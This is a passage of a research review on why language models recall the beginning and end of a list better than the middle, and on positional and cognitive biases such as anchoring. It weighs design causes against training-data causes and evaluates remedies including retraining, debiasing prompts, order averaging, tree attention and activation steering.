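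Most of the evidence concerns recency, which models seem to learn rather than get from their design. GPT-J marks positions in a way that could favour nearby tokens, but the smallest Pythia model uses the same kind of markers and showed no recency effect. GPT-J's recall also improved at first as the gap between the list and the question grew, whereas such a design should make it worse. Models need not have learned recency from human memory habits, though, because in almost any text the next word depends more on nearby words than on distant ones.

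Primacy, by contrast, appeared in Pythia models of every size. Janik's two arguments don't apply to it, so it could still come from the design.

### Lists of random words

In *Lost in the Middle*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama 3.2 1B from scratch without any human writing. The training data was 100,000 lists of 64 randomly chosen nouns, so the order of the nouns contained no trace of human memory or opinion. The models performed two tasks from psychology. In free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order. In running span, it had to repeat only the last few items, between one and seven of them.

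On free recall, all three models remembered almost everything, so primacy showed mainly in the order of their answers. They tended to start with the first item and continue in order, as people often do. The training did not favor starting there, because the researchers had shuffled the correct answers. The underlying preference may be small, though. If a model always outputs its most likely word, even a slight preference for the first item would make it start there every time.

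On running span, the models recalled the most recent items best, which the task made almost inevitable. If the number of final items to recall is equally likely to be anything from one to seven, the model needs the last item in every trial, the fourth from last in four trials out of seven, and the seventh from last in one.

When the researchers trained models on both tasks together, the two GPT-2 models recalled the beginning and end of the list better than the middle. Llama still recalled nearly everything, but it now started its answers from both ends of the list. In a further experiment, the models saw a list of random symbols, then saw a few of them again and had to supply the ones that followed. Training on a mixture of questions about the whole list and questions about its end again produced a U-shaped recall curve, which was much shallower for Llama.

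A model can therefore recall the middle of a list poorly without learning from human text. But the better recall of recent items came from a task that required them more often, so it is an effect of the data, though not an inherited human error. The small networks of Wu and colleagues, described in the first section, fit this account because they did worst in the middle only when their training data favoured both ends.

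### Other designs on the same task

To find the source of primacy, Salvatore and colleagues also trained a recurrent network and T5 on free recall. The recurrent network reads a list one item at a time and updates a running summary, while T5 reads without a causal mask. The recurrent network recalled the beginning of the list almost perfectly and usually started with the first item. T5 recalled all positions about equally well and was equally likely to start anywhere, as expected with shuffled answers.

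Since the task and the lists were the same, the difference most likely comes from the design. Salvatore and colleagues attribute primacy to autoregressive processing, in which each step depends only on earlier ones. But T5 also writes its answers one token at a time, so the important difference is probably in how it reads the list. A recurrent network doesn't need a causal mask, because when it processes an item it hasn't yet read the later ones. Primacy therefore seems to come from reading in order, and a causal mask is only one way to impose that.

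In GPT-2 and Llama, primacy also seems to involve attention sinks. These are early tokens that draw most of the attention in parts of a network, although they carry little meaning. To find them, Salvatore and colleagues calculated the average attention that token k receives from itself and all later tokens,

α(k) = (Aₖₖ + … + A_Tₖ) ÷ (T − k + 1),

where Aᵢₖ is the share of its attention that token i gives to token k, and T is the number of tokens. They then disrupted attention in every layer where this average exceeded 0.8 for the first token.

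On free recall, accuracy fell most for the first item but also fell along the rest of the list. On the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve entirely, while Llama got worse only near the beginning. Performance on running span did not change significantly.

This intervention was crude because it disrupted everything those layers do, not just the sinks. The running span result shows that the models still worked, but repeating seven recent words is easier than repeating 64. In a more convincing control experiment, disrupting attention at the first token harmed recall of the whole list, while disrupting it at other positions harmed recall only near those positions.

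Changes to the design can also move or weaken the sinks. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which the first few tokens formed a shared prefix that all later tokens could draw on. Sinks then appeared on every prefix token instead of only on the first. Softmax, the function that turns attention scores into shares, gives every visible token a share above zero. Sinks weakened when researchers replaced it with a function that could give some tokens no share.

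### The arithmetic of a causal mask

A simple calculation shows how strongly a causal mask favours early tokens. Before training, a network spreads its attention roughly evenly, so the third token gives a third of its attention to itself and a third to each of the two tokens before it. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, add up all the attention that a position receives and call the total its positional privilege. With even attention, the privilege of position j in a text of n tokens is

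Φ(j) = L × (1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/n),

where L is the number of layers. The sum starts at 1/j because earlier tokens can't attend to token j, and each later token i divides its attention into i equal parts. With eight tokens and one layer, the first token has a privilege of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8 = 2.72, while the last has only 1/8.

A model predicts the next word from the last token, so each position affects the prediction through its influence on that token. In an eight-token sequence, one layer of even attention gives every token the same influence on the last one. After two layers, the early tokens have more influence because they also reach the last token through the tokens in between. Each token's influence is then the sum of its one-layer influences on all eight positions, divided by eight.

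Real networks also have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and so carry each token's own information forward. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) includes them in the calculation. The last column of the table weights attention and the residual connection equally in each layer.

| Position | Privilege, one layer | Influence on last token, one layer (%) | Two layers (%) | Two layers with residual connections (%) |
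|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 12.5 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| 2 | 1.72 | 12.5 | 21.5 | 11.6 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 12.5 | 15.2 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 12.5 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 12.5 | 5.4 | 7.6 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 12.5 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 12.5 | 1.6 | 31.6 |

The last column has the shape of a lopsided U. The imbalance grows with depth. For a long text and H layers without residual connections, Chowdhury shows that the influence at relative position x is

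(ln 1/x)^(H − 1) ÷ (H − 1)!,

where x runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, and the average influence is 1. With five layers, a token 1% of the way into the text has an influence of about 19, while a token halfway through has about 0.01.

Chowdhury then measured influence in Qwen2 0.5B, a model with 24 layers, by calculating how strongly a slight change to each of 2,048 tokens would affect the last one. The untrained model had a U-shaped curve, with or without its usual position markers. Its most influential positions had about 100 times the influence of its least influential ones. In the pretrained version, the ratio was about 1,000. Human text can't explain the curve in the untrained model, but training on it may have helped deepen the curve.

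In the untrained network, however, only the last token benefits from its position at the end. In a real prompt, that token usually belongs to the question, not to the list the model has to remember. Chowdhury found that pretraining spread this advantage over the final 10–15% of the text. Better recall of the last few list items therefore still seems to depend on training, as it did for Salvatore and colleagues' models.

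The calculation with residual connections also describes trained models better. Wu and colleagues left these connections out of their proof that the first token's influence displaces all the others, which doesn't happen in real models. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) estimates the strength of the residual connections in each layer of ten pretrained models and uses it to predict the influence of each position. To match the measured curve, the predicted influence would have to move an average of 9% of the text's length with these estimates, compared with 62% without residual connections. The researchers also changed the strength of attention in six models, and influence at the start and end of the text moved in the predicted direction in all 24 comparisons.

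Position markers are another part of the design that can favour recent tokens. In one common scheme, attention to a token shrinks by a factor of e^m with each step of distance. Without residual connections, Wu and colleagues calculate that the most influential token is then about

t ÷ (e^m − 1)

tokens back, where t is the number of layers. If m is 0.1, the peak is about 114 tokens back with 12 layers and 228 with 24. Adding layers pulls influence toward the beginning of the text, and a stronger decay pulls it toward the end.

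These studies measure influence rather than accuracy, and a model might answer correctly about a token with little influence. Both Chowdhury and Herasimchyk et al. leave the link between influence and accuracy to later work. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) derives primacy, recency and the U-shape mathematically, but only under certain conditions. A causal mask with residual connections therefore doesn't have to produce a U-shape in every trained model.

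A bias that exists before training may depend on the network's random starting values as well as its architecture. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that untrained transformers, the kind of network behind most chatbots, strongly prefer certain output tokens. The starting values determine which tokens they prefer, and traces of the preference survive training.

### Order effects without attention

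Mamba models have no attention, so attention sinks and the calculation in the table don't apply to them. Yet *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a U-shaped curve in Falcon Mamba 7B. The researchers gave the model lists of up to 128 facts such as "Mike likes Sara" and asked about one of them. The dip in the middle was deeper when every fact used the same verb.

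Mamba stores its running summary in many separate channels. With each new token, a channel multiplies its old contents by numbers between 0 and 1 and adds something from the token. If those numbers are always 0.9, only 0.5% of a token's contribution remains after 50 more tokens. If they are always 0.999, 95% remains. This decay favours recent items, but a small group of channels loses information very slowly. Stopping these channels from carrying the first fact forward made the model much worse at recalling it, while doing the same to randomly chosen channels made little difference.

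Slow forgetting explains how the model can retain early facts, but not why it recalls the first fact better than one in the middle. Part of the reason may be that the summary starts out empty. When the researchers filled it with random numbers in one layer, recall of facts in the middle improved and the curve became flatter.

Adding random words between the list and the question weakened the recency effect. Accuracy fell throughout the list, especially for the most recent facts. People show a similar pattern in classic memory experiments, where a distracting task after a list mainly harms recall of its last items.

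Falcon Mamba was trained on human text, so these results can't separate the effects of its design from those of its data. Comparing it with other pretrained models doesn't solve this problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025) tested four transformers and three models based wholly or partly on running summaries. Each prompt was a string of random tokens in which one token appeared several times, followed by a different token each time. The prompt ended with the repeated token, and the researchers measured which of those following tokens the model predicted next. They averaged the results over thousands of prompts so that the meanings of particular tokens wouldn't matter.

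Mistral, a transformer, favoured successors near the end of the prompt, while a Falcon Mamba model favoured those near the beginning. Gemma, another transformer, favoured the middle when there were few repetitions and later positions when there were more. The two kinds of design did not differ consistently. Reading in order may make some order effect likely in both, but its direction seems to depend on the details of the model and the task.

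### Must every causal model be biased?

*Bias by Necessity*, by Wu, Guo and Yiu, makes the much stronger claim that primacy and anchoring are mathematically unavoidable in any language model with a causal mask. The argument starts from a lemma that positional privilege always falls from one position to the next. This is true when attention is even, as in the table above, but it can fail when attention is uneven, as in the three-token counterexample in the next table.

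| | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from token 1 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Attention from token 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | – |
| Attention from token 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Total received | 1.25 | 1.70 | 0.05 |

The second token receives more attention than the first because it attends mostly to itself and the third token attends almost entirely to it. The proof doesn't account for such cases. It compares two positions by counting the attention the earlier one receives before the later one appears, and it treats all the attention they receive afterwards as equal.

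Theorem 1 states that for any causal model, some input will produce a different output when its order is reversed. The paper calls this primacy bias, but a model that always chose the last option would also meet the definition, so the theorem shows only that order can matter. The theorem also assumes that a model's output depends on position, which is close to the conclusion. A network with position markers and no causal mask can satisfy that assumption too, so the theorem doesn't identify the mask as the cause.

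Theorem 2 is about anchoring. It states that if an anchor comes before a question, the answer must contain some information about the anchor:

I(answer; anchor | question) ≥ I_min > 0,

where I measures how much knowing the anchor reduces uncertainty about the answer to a given question. The proof adds up what every layer carries from the anchor to the question. This assumes that later layers can't cancel the anchor's effect. If one layer adds 3 to a value and the next subtracts 3, nothing is left, even though both layers attended to the anchor. A model that answered "7" to every question would also satisfy the theorem's stated assumptions, and its answers would contain no information about any anchor.

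The paper's numerical estimate can also be impossibly high. For a typical model with 32 layers, Wu, Guo and Yiu estimate that an answer must contain at least 32 × 0.05 × 2 = 3.2 nats (a unit of information) about the anchor, though they call this estimate rough. But if an experiment uses one high and one low anchor equally often, the anchor contains only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, so no answer could contain 3.2 nats about it. Nor does information about the anchor prove anchoring, because an answer that moved away from the anchor would contain information about it too.

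The theorems therefore describe how an irrelevant number can affect the answer unless a model learns to block or ignore it, but they don't prove that anchoring or primacy is inevitable. A third theorem concerns what it takes to remove order effects by averaging over different orders.

### Testing the theory on models and people

Wu, Guo and Yiu also tested anchoring in 12 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 70B. They placed an anchor in one of eight sentences before asking for an estimate. Anchors in earlier sentences had a stronger effect, although later ones were closer to the question. An exponential decline explained 89% of the variation in the averages, compared with 81% for a power law and 74% for a straight line.

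This is evidence of primacy in anchoring, but it doesn't establish the cause. All 12 models had learned from human text and presumably had a causal mask, so a bias from either source could produce the decline. The curve also doesn't match the theory's prediction for even attention, since the sums in the table above don't fall exponentially.

In the first of two human experiments, 289 people made eight numerical estimates, such as the length of the Nile. Some saw the anchor before reading background information and others saw it afterwards. The researchers calculated

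anchoring index = |estimate − anchor| ÷ |true value − anchor|,

so a lower number means that the answer stayed closer to the anchor. If the true value is 100 and the anchor is 20, an estimate of 60 gives 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5. The average was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came last. As in the models, early anchors had more effect.

The theory also predicted that this difference would be 0.35 to 0.55 standard deviations, and the paper reports 0.52. However, the paper's own averages and standard deviations imply about 0.79, and its test statistic implies about 0.76, both outside the predicted range. The prediction also depends almost entirely on a constant from earlier research on human anchoring, and little on the models. The theory multiplies this constant by 1 − e^(−0.0127 × 4), which is only about 0.05, so the constant must be between about 7 and 11 to produce the predicted range.

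In the second experiment, 175 people made estimates while remembering a number with either two or six digits. Early anchors had a larger advantage when the number was longer. People who did better on a separate test of working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time, were less affected by the anchor's position. This suggests that the human effect depends partly on limited memory. A language model has no such difficulty holding six digits, because the whole prompt remains available to it. Wu, Guo and Yiu acknowledge that the mechanisms differ, and argue only that people and models face a similar problem because both process information in sequence. If they are right, models could be more affected by early anchors than by later ones without having learned this from people.

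### How much training can change

Training can remove a tendency that comes from the architecture. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem either in the middle or at the end of a long text of other, solved problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the text was about 64,000 tokens long, for an older and a newer model from each of four Chinese developers.

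| Developer | Older model, end | Older model, middle | Newer model, end | Newer model, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | 96 | 8 | 100 | 68 |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 90 | 56 | 96 | 98 |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | 98 | 92 | 94 | 96 |
| DeepSeek | 98 | 98 | 100 | 96 |

Three of the four newer models did about equally well in both positions. They presumably still read text in order, so a causal mask doesn't force a model to miss information in the middle of a text. The developers may have changed other parts of the design as well as the training, and the newer Xiaomi and Zhipu models are from more powerful product lines than the older ones.

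The gap returned when the surrounding text consisted of unanswered questions, with all four newer models scoring 16 to 56 percentage points lower on problems in the middle than on those at the end. In shorter texts of 8,000 tokens, repeating the problem at the end brought every model to within four points of its usual accuracy for that position. The models could therefore solve the problems, but many may have had trouble recognising which one to answer. Among the five older models in the study, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. Both position and distraction contributed to the errors. The researchers didn't place problems at the beginning, so their results can't show whether the models also had a primacy effect.

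Tracking one model through training gives clearer evidence that training matters. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) examined Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B as it continued pretraining on long texts. At first, the model gave correct answers an especially low probability when the relevant sentence was between 30% and 80% of the way through a text. This weakness shrank considerably as training continued.

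## Which remedies work for which kind of failure?

Hunyuan improved even though its causal mask presumably stayed in place, so a remedy can reduce an error without removing its cause. The choice of remedy still matters. In one comparison of order effects, shuffling the options during training made little difference, while changing the attention pattern eliminated the effects.

### Changing the training text

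The most direct remedy for an inherited error is to remove it from the training text and train the model again. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports a test of this on social prejudice, using small models and a text collection from the BabyLM challenge. About 3.4% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them reduced the models' bias significantly and slightly harmed their general performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance about as much but reduced bias less, so the smaller amount of text was not the main reason bias fell.

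The researchers also had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences without changing their meaning. This reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because Llama introduced its own biases or because the politer sentences still expressed the same prejudices.

Removing the sentences changed the training text but not the system's design, so the result is better evidence of inheritance than a correlation between a model's stereotypes and its training text. *Rewriting History* (2025) describes a general procedure for such experiments and applies it to factual knowledge and gender bias. Researchers modify selected pretraining documents and then retrain the model.

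Anchoring and loss aversion are harder to remove this way. Itzhak and colleagues suggest finding and excluding the training examples that cause a bias, or penalising biased behaviour in the training objective, but they tested neither. Toxic sentences are fairly easy to identify, but a framing effect may be spread over millions of ordinary sentences, none of which is wrong by itself.

### Telling a model to avoid bias

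Changing a prompt costs much less than retraining a model, but the effects vary. *CogBias* reports tests on GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B of debiasing instructions, such as to think carefully and rely only on objective facts. Without the instructions, the models chose the first option in opinion surveys about 78% of the time. The instructions reduced the effect of position on their choices by about 40 points on a 100-point scale. They also raised accuracy by 5.9 points on stories that invite a stereotype but don't contain the answer.

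However, accuracy fell by 4.4 points on judgement biases such as anchoring. It rose from 18% to 24% for framing but fell from 43% to 22% for hyperbolic discounting. "Accuracy" here means giving the same answer as without the misleading element, so an instruction that changed the answers for another reason may also have lowered the score. But giving models Bini and colleagues' summary of human biases to avoid also made their choices less rational.

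Kraishan tried a narrower instruction, to repeat every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five test items, but only by 0.015 on average, from a typical score of about 0.16. With so few items, the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.057).

For stereotypes, having a model revise its own answer works better. In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) adapted five exercises that psychologists use to reduce prejudice in people, such as imagining someone who defies the stereotype or taking that person's point of view. They gave these to three models as worked examples in the prompt, as training data, or as steps for revising a first answer. Revision, with or without the training, ranked above eleven existing methods across five tests of stereotypes. Training alone helped only modestly. The five exercises worked about equally well, so the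 benefit may come from checking an answer for stereotypes rather than from any particular exercise. The models mostly kept their accuracy on reasoning tests.

A lower average can also hide an inconsistency. *DeFrame* (2026) reports that several debiasing prompts reduced bias or harmful answers overall, but results often still differed between two framings of the same question. Its method has the model consider both framings before giving a final answer.

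### Warnings and inoculation

Psychologists have found that people resist misinformation better if they first get a warning and a weak example of it with a rebuttal. They call this inoculation. Kanaan and colleagues tested similar messages on models that had acted on false notices. One remedy was a simple warning. Two others, modelled on inoculation, added misleading examples written by AI, in the style of either news reports or the notices themselves. Another reminded the model of the credibility rating it had just given. The table shows how often the models acted on notices, in percent.

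| Model | False, no remedy | False, warning | False, notice-style examples | False, reminder | Genuine, no remedy | Genuine, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75 | 53 | 63 | 63 | 96 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83 | 79 | 82 | 56 | 99 | 97 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72 | 52 | 57 | 51 | 99 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29 | 7 | 11 | 11 | 89 | 48 |

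The simple warning significantly reduced harmful actions in every model except Qwen3, compared with an unrelated message of the same length. Neither inoculation message did better than the warning in any model. The warning also made some models less useful. Gemini almost stopped acting on false notices but ignored about half of the genuine ones.

All three messages improved how well the models' ratings distinguished false notices from genuine ones. Even Qwen3's ratings improved, but it still acted on nearly all the notices. A remedy that improves a model's stated judgement may therefore do little to change its behaviour.

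Training on the behaviour itself had a larger effect. Kanaan and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the right action, then tested them on 204 real scam messages and false claims. Llama acted on 27% of these, down from 78%, and Gemma on 16%, down from 87%. Copies trained only on the genuine notices acted on nearly all of the attacks, so extra training by itself did not help. The training on both kinds of notice also made Gemma complete fewer genuine requests, 84% compared with 99% for the copy trained only on genuine notices. Without the step in which models first rate a notice, Llama acted on 71% of the attacks and Gemma on 44%, and Llama's result varied widely between training runs.

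### Averaging over orders

To reduce an order effect, a researcher can ask the same question with the options in different orders and average the model's probabilities for each option. This is manageable with four options, which have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, but ten options have 3,628,800.

The third theorem in *Bias by Necessity*, by Wu, Guo and Yiu, concerns this cost. To remove order effects exactly by averaging, a model has to process all n! orders of n items. Averaging over k random orders instead leaves an expected error of at most

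C ÷ √k,

where C is the standard deviation of the answer's probability across orders. C can't exceed 0.5, a value it reaches when the model is certain of an answer in half of the orders and rules it out in the other half. Reducing the error to 0.01 in this worst case takes (0.5 ÷ 0.01)² = 2,500 runs. The paper puts the number "on the order of" 10,000, which is four times what its own formula gives. If C is 0.1, 100 runs are enough, and with four options, 24 runs give the exact average anyway.

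The theorem also doesn't show that every exact remedy needs this many runs. According to its proof, a different attention pattern would avoid the averaging, and some order effects cancel in far fewer runs. *BayesBench* (2026) rotates the options so that each one appears once in every position, which takes five runs for five options instead of 120. Suppose a model would give an option a probability of 0.40 if position didn't matter, and the four positions add 0.15, 0, −0.05 and −0.10. Over four rotations the option gets 0.55, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and the average is exactly 0.40. This works only if each position always adds the same amount.

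Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, give an example from Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model that they had compressed further. Asked what would be most useful at home in a power failure, it chose option A in all four rotations of the answers, so it was right only once. But when its probabilities were averaged over the rotations, the correct answer, flashlights and batteries, came first with 0.38, and the next most likely option had 0.24. Across 1,200 questions, averaging four rotations raised the uncompressed model's accuracy from 49% to 55%, and that of the larger Qwen3 1.7B from 67% to 71%. Order still mattered after averaging. When the researchers reversed the options and rotated them again, the new average favoured a different answer on 19% of the questions for the smaller model and 15% for the larger one.

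*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) compared eight remedies on a small model that chooses from a list of options. The table shows results for several of them, averaged over seven tests. The last column is average accuracy minus the share of questions the model got right in every order tested.

| Remedy | Average accuracy (%) | Loss from order (points) |
|---|---|---|
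| None | 67.9 | 10.4 |
| Correcting for the model's preferred positions | 67.9 | 12.5 |
| Training twice on the data, with new orders each time | 68.6 | 9.8 |
| Averaging 2 random orders | 68.3 | 7.0 |
| Averaging 8 random orders | 68.7 | 3.5 |
| Making a shortlist, then averaging its rotations | 68.5 | 0 |
| Reading the question and each option separately | 60.5 | 0 |
| New attention pattern, no retraining | 66.8 | 0 |
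| New attention pattern, with retraining | 67.9 | 0 |

Correcting for preferred positions failed, probably because the model favoured different positions on different questions. That would also explain why rotation doesn't fully cancel the effect in practice. The shortlist method removed the effect but needed 14 to 32 times as much text processing.

Order effects tend to grow with the number of options. The worst-case accuracy of OpenAI's Decisions API, a commercial service for such choices, was 98% of its average accuracy with four options but only 44% with 151. Part of this increase comes from the way it was measured. Liu and colleagues tested as many orders as there were options, so a question with 151 options had many more chances to go wrong.

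### Changing what a model can read

The attention pattern in the last two rows is called tree attention. Each option can draw on the question and its own earlier tokens, but not on the other options, and all the options start from the same position number. A final token then draws on everything to make the choice. This gives the model no information about the order of the options, so order can't affect its answer. A model that reads the question and options separately also has no information about order, but its options can't draw on the question. It did especially badly on questions containing "not", getting 44% right compared with 68% for the unmodified model.

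Both the attention pattern and the position markers have to change if a model is to give the same output for every order of a set of items. *Set-LLM* (2025) cites a proof that a model with a causal mask can work out the order of its input even without position markers. Its design removes both the mask and the markers, and guarantees the same output for every order. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) takes the same approach for models that also read images.

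Sometimes removing the causal mask is enough to make a task possible. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) proves that a simple type of network with a causal mask cannot learn to restore a shuffled sequence to its original order, even when it is given a description of the shuffle. In an experiment, removing the mask raised accuracy from chance to nearly perfect.

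These designs suit lists whose order carries no meaning. They don't work for a whole text, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would become the same input.

Replacing the tokenizer has given less consistent results, as the byte-model experiments showed. If a model can run code, an easier solution is a one-line program that counts the Rs in "strawberry". The tokenizer still hides the letters from the model, so the error may return when it answers without the program. An outside record, such as a database, could help with outdated values by supplying the kind of summary that let models track the warehouse items. But tools can also make an error more harmful, as when a model that accepts a false notice is able to make payments.

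### Steering a model's internal state

*CogBias* also describes an attempt to remove biases inside Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts containing the same question. One prompt encouraged a mental shortcut, for instance by suggesting that options listed first may deserve closer attention, and the other discouraged it. They averaged the model's internal states for each kind of prompt and took the difference between the averages, v, as the direction of the bias. While the model was answering, they replaced its internal state h at one layer with

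h′ = h − αv,

where α is the strength of the change.

The best settings reduced the bias score by 26–32%. The paper also reports that Llama's average accuracy on 25 other tests fell by less than one percentage point, but the researchers ran those tests at an α of 0.1, while Llama's large reductions in bias required an α of 1.6 to 3. The next table shows the bias reductions and accuracy changes at the settings they used for the 25 tests.

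| Kind of bias | Llama: bias reduction (%) | Llama: accuracy (points) | Qwen: bias reduction (%) | Qwen: accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement, such as anchoring | 6.2 | +0.1 | 13.5 | −19.0 |
| Order of two options being compared | 4.7 | +0.3 | 12.8 | −10.8 |
| Stereotypes | 8.7 | −0.9 | 14.3 | −0.3 |
| Option order in opinion surveys | 7.1 | 0.0 | 15.1 | −1.1 |

Stronger steering can severely reduce a model's accuracy. In a preliminary test with ten simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at an α of 0.5 and to zero at 1 or more. Such a model may give fewer biased answers only because it gives fewer sensible answers of any kind.

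The researchers also steered the models in random directions. At an α of 1.5, this reduced bias about as much as the learned directions did, and none of the eight comparisons showed a significant difference. The paper reports a small overall advantage for the learned directions, but the random ones did slightly better in three of the eight. A direction learned from one kind of bias also worked about as well on the others. The reductions therefore probably come largely from disturbing the model and don't show that the researchers found where it stores each bias.

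### Why a successful remedy doesn't reveal the cause

In the *CogBias* experiments, a sentence in the prompt greatly reduced the preference for the first option. If that preference came from the causal mask, its cause was still there, since the prompt didn't change the architecture, and the preference could return with a different prompt.

Fixing a failure by changing the architecture can be just as misleading about its cause. Tree attention hides the order of the options, so it would remove a preference for first options even if the model had learned it from people. Liu and colleagues balanced their training data so that the right answer was equally common in every position, which makes that training an unlikely source of the preference. But they started from a pretrained Qwen3 model, which could already have learned it from human text.

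Extra reasoning can reduce both inherited errors and errors caused by the system's design, so an improvement doesn't show which kind of error it was. A model can use the extra reasoning to spell out a word whose letters are obscured by tokenization, or to reject a tempting answer that it learned from people. A remedy's failure isn't conclusive either. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, training on shuffled options barely reduced order effects, but the repeated training also seems to have caused overfitting, which may have cancelled much of the benefit.

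### Is a less biased model a better decision maker?

In all these trials, a reduction in bias counts as an improvement. Dentella and colleagues accept this for social stereotypes but not for cognitive biases in general, because mental shortcuts often help people. They point out that, given the available alternatives, a doctor may describe a treatment by its survival rate instead of its mortality rate to help the patient decide.

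They also argue that removing a bias doesn't make a model neutral. Suppose a self-driving car is heading for three pedestrians and could turn and hit one instead. A car biased toward inaction goes straight. Correcting the bias makes it turn, which is also a moral choice. Whether a bias is useful depends on the situation and the people involved, so someone has to decide which biases a model should keep. Users who already trust machines too much may wrongly assume that a "debiased" model is impartial.

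These arguments are convincing for preferences, but less so for errors of consistency. Kraishan counts as bias any shift caused by a detail irrelevant to the decision, so a model can be at fault even when nobody knows the right answer. Dentella and colleagues extend their argument to the yes–no bias, but a model with that bias can recommend opposite actions depending on the question's wording, and no moral view supports both. There is also direct evidence that removing order effects does no harm, since averaging over orders slightly raised accuracy in both Khan and colleagues' and Liu and colleagues' experiments.

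Consistency alone doesn't determine which answer a model should give, and here Dentella and colleagues' point holds. Someone who strongly dislikes losses may want financial advice that accounts for this, and a model with no loss aversion could advise them badly. But they would gain nothing from advice that changes with the order in which the investments are listed.
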